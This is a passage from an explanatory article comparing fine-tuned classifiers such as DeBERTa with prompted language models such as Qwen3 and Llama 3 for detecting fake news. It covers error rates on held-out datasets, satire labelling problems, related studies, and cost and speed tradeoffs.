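The table compares per-class results for DeBERTa, trained on the nine other datasets, and Qwen3, prompted without examples. These results show the kinds of errors behind the scores above.

| Held-out dataset | DeBERTa: real items flagged | DeBERTa: fakes missed | Qwen3: real items flagged | Qwen3: fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 52% | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| CIDII | 95% | 2% | 7% | 9% |
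| FakeVsSatire | 87% | 7% | 99% | 2% |
| Fakes (Syrian war) | 63% | 33% | 10% | 91% |
| Horne | 20% | 36% | 41% | 6% |
| Infodemic | 63% | 15% | 9% | 26% |
| ISOT | 9% | 25% | 0% | 48% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 95% | 4% | 49% | 32% |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 83% | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| PolitiFact | 21% | 52% | 7% | 46% |

DeBERTa usually classified unfamiliar material as fake. It flagged 95 per cent of LIAR's true claims and 83 per cent of the genuine texts about the Notre-Dame fire. DistilBERT had made much the same error with Reuters' world news, and RoBERTa with ordinary users' true tweets about COVID-19. A platform that used such a detector on a new subject would overwhelm its moderators with false alarms.

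Qwen3 more often mistook false items for real ones. Llama 3 did so even more, missing 44 per cent of the false COVID-19 posts and 67 per cent of LIAR's false claims. Qwen3 missed 91 per cent of the false war reports, and Llama 3 missed all of them. This fits Tahmasebi and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 tended to accept fakes written in a neutral tone.

The results show no sign of a general bias against entertainment news in the prompted models. Qwen3 wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the genuine gossip articles and Llama 3 flagged 10 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for DeBERTa. But a model's bias may change with the prompt. On the Celebrity test set of 100 articles, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the genuine articles when the prompt contained no examples and 38 per cent when it contained six.

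#### When satire counts as real

Qwen3 and Llama 3 each flagged as fake 99 per cent of the "real" articles in FakeVsSatire, all of which are satire. The dataset was built to separate satire from fake news, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues fitted it to their two labels by counting satire as real. But their prompt for both models defined real news as "factually accurate, verifiable, and presented objectively". Satire, such as a report that Hillary Clinton died in a bridge collapse, does not meet that definition, so the models were correct to flag it.

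The real class in Horne also includes satire, which probably explains many of Qwen3's false alarms there. A fine-tuned encoder avoids this problem because it learns whatever distinction the labels make. Without these two datasets, Qwen3 trails DeBERTa within a dataset by an average of 0.065 instead of 0.100, and it matches logistic regression.

Other datasets also have labelling problems. Thibault and colleagues collected 75 misinformation datasets and found that most of those they assessed contain items that are ambiguous or impossible to judge. They also warn that, even with good labels, comparing a language model's answers with fixed categories may no longer measure its performance accurately.

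### Why other studies favour fine-tuning

Several studies have found fine-tuning clearly better than prompting. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 could often recognise fake news and give sensible reasons, but was less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. They then trained a small detector that also received GPT-3.5's explanations, and it did better than either model alone.

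In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) covered ten datasets in five languages. Three are about fake news, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The others concern extreme partisanship, political leaning and harmful tweets. Fine-tuning usually outperformed prompting, and the researchers call it the most reliable way to adapt a model to such tasks.

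These results do not contradict those of Dell'Oglio and colleagues. Hu's team and Maggini's both trained and tested on the same collections, and in that design DeBERTa also beat every prompted model on average. The ranking reverses only when the test data come from other collections. Prompted models don't learn patterns specific to one dataset, which lowers their scores on that dataset but keeps those patterns from misleading them on others.

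Learning a dataset's patterns can greatly improve a model's score, as Maggini and colleagues' results on English headlines from FakeNewsNet show. With about 17 tokens of text per item, RoBERTa-large reached an F1 of 0.893, while the best prompted model reached 0.623. A fine-tuned model can learn that "Brad Pitt" points to "fake" in this dataset, but a prompted model isn't given that information. About three-quarters of the headlines are real, and always answering "real" would give an F1 of 0.63 by the same measure, so even the best prompted model did no better than it would have by ignoring the text.

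Part of the gap may be due to answers in an irregular format, which Maggini and colleagues counted as errors. They suspect that instructions in languages with less training text confused the models. On the Spanish dataset, half of whose articles are fake, Mistral Nemo had an accuracy of only 16.8 per cent when it had to reason step by step before answering, whereas guessing would give 50. Fine-tuning did not always help where the prompt worked. Qwen2.5 scored 0.678 on the same articles with a few examples in the prompt and 0.675 after fine-tuning.

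Maggini and colleagues fine-tuned generative models as well as encoders. These models had 7 to 12 billion weights and were tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.907 on the three fake-news datasets. The paper reports an average of 0.815 for the encoder ModernBERT-large, but the model's three scores (0.846, 0.863 and 0.941) average 0.883. Using the corrected average, Llama leads by about two points, with a model about twenty times the size. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned Llama on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, where it could fail in the same way as the encoders.

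#### Larger commercial models

Llama 3, Qwen3 and Zephyr are small by current standards. *ProBel* (2026) includes two larger commercial models, but it tests propaganda detection, which concerns persuasion techniques rather than whether a story is true. The scores are macro-F1.

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.505 | 0.673 |
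| Best small open model, prompted | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.763 | 0.735 |

A small open model did better than both commercial ones in each language, and fine-tuning did better still. Size and general ability are evidently not enough for a model to draw the line between propaganda and ordinary persuasion where a dataset's makers drew it. The same may be true of vague labels such as "unreliable", but detecting false news also requires factual knowledge, which larger models usually have more of. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-5 or its successors would detect false news.

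### Cost, speed and the choice between the two

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran all their experiments on one powerful graphics processor. Training DeBERTa took four minutes on the gossip articles and 5.4 hours on ISOT, while training logistic regression on ISOT took half a minute. Once trained, DeBERTa classified an ISOT article in 0.004 seconds. Llama 3 and Zephyr took about one second per text, and Qwen3 took 1.5.

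At these speeds, DeBERTa would classify a million articles in 67 minutes and Qwen3 in 17 days. Qwen3 could classify about 13,000 articles in the time it takes to train DeBERTa on ISOT, so prompting can be quicker overall for a small job. Prompting also saves the cost of labelling, which is usually much greater than the cost of computing. The times come from a setup that handled the prompted models' texts one call at a time, and faster software would narrow the gap.

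How accurate each approach will be depends on how much of the incoming material resembles the training data. In the experiments, DeBERTa averaged 0.83 within a dataset and about 0.54 after training on a single other one, while Qwen3 averaged 0.73. If a share $w$ of new texts resembles the training data, the two are equally accurate when

$$0.83\,w + 0.54\,(1 - w) = 0.73$$

which gives $w \approx 0.66$. By this rough calculation, the fine-tuned encoder is the better choice only if at least two-thirds of the texts are of a familiar kind. Most real changes are milder than a switch to a different dataset, which favours the encoder. On the other hand, the score of 0.83 comes from random splits, and some of it rests on spurious cues that may stop working at any time.

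Neither number measures performance on the task that platforms face. Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers for *The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety* and concluded that the tasks studied often differ in important ways from the problems of online services, and that the test data are often unrepresentative. Scores also depend heavily on the make-up of the data. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained and tested on all ten datasets pooled in their natural proportions, Naive Bayes scored 0.85 overall and Llama 3 only 0.62. But ISOT supplied 62 per cent of the texts, and the same Naive Bayes model scored 0.33 on the gossip articles.

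One compromise is to have a fast encoder screen every text and pass only the suspicious ones to a slower language model. This would work for familiar subjects but save much less time on new ones, because the encoder would also pass on most of the genuine texts. DeBERTa flagged 63 per cent of the real COVID-19 posts when its training data contained nothing on the pandemic. A few hundred labelled examples would correct this. Until these are collected, a prompted model is probably the better choice for a new subject, provided that someone checks both its "real" and its "fake" verdicts.
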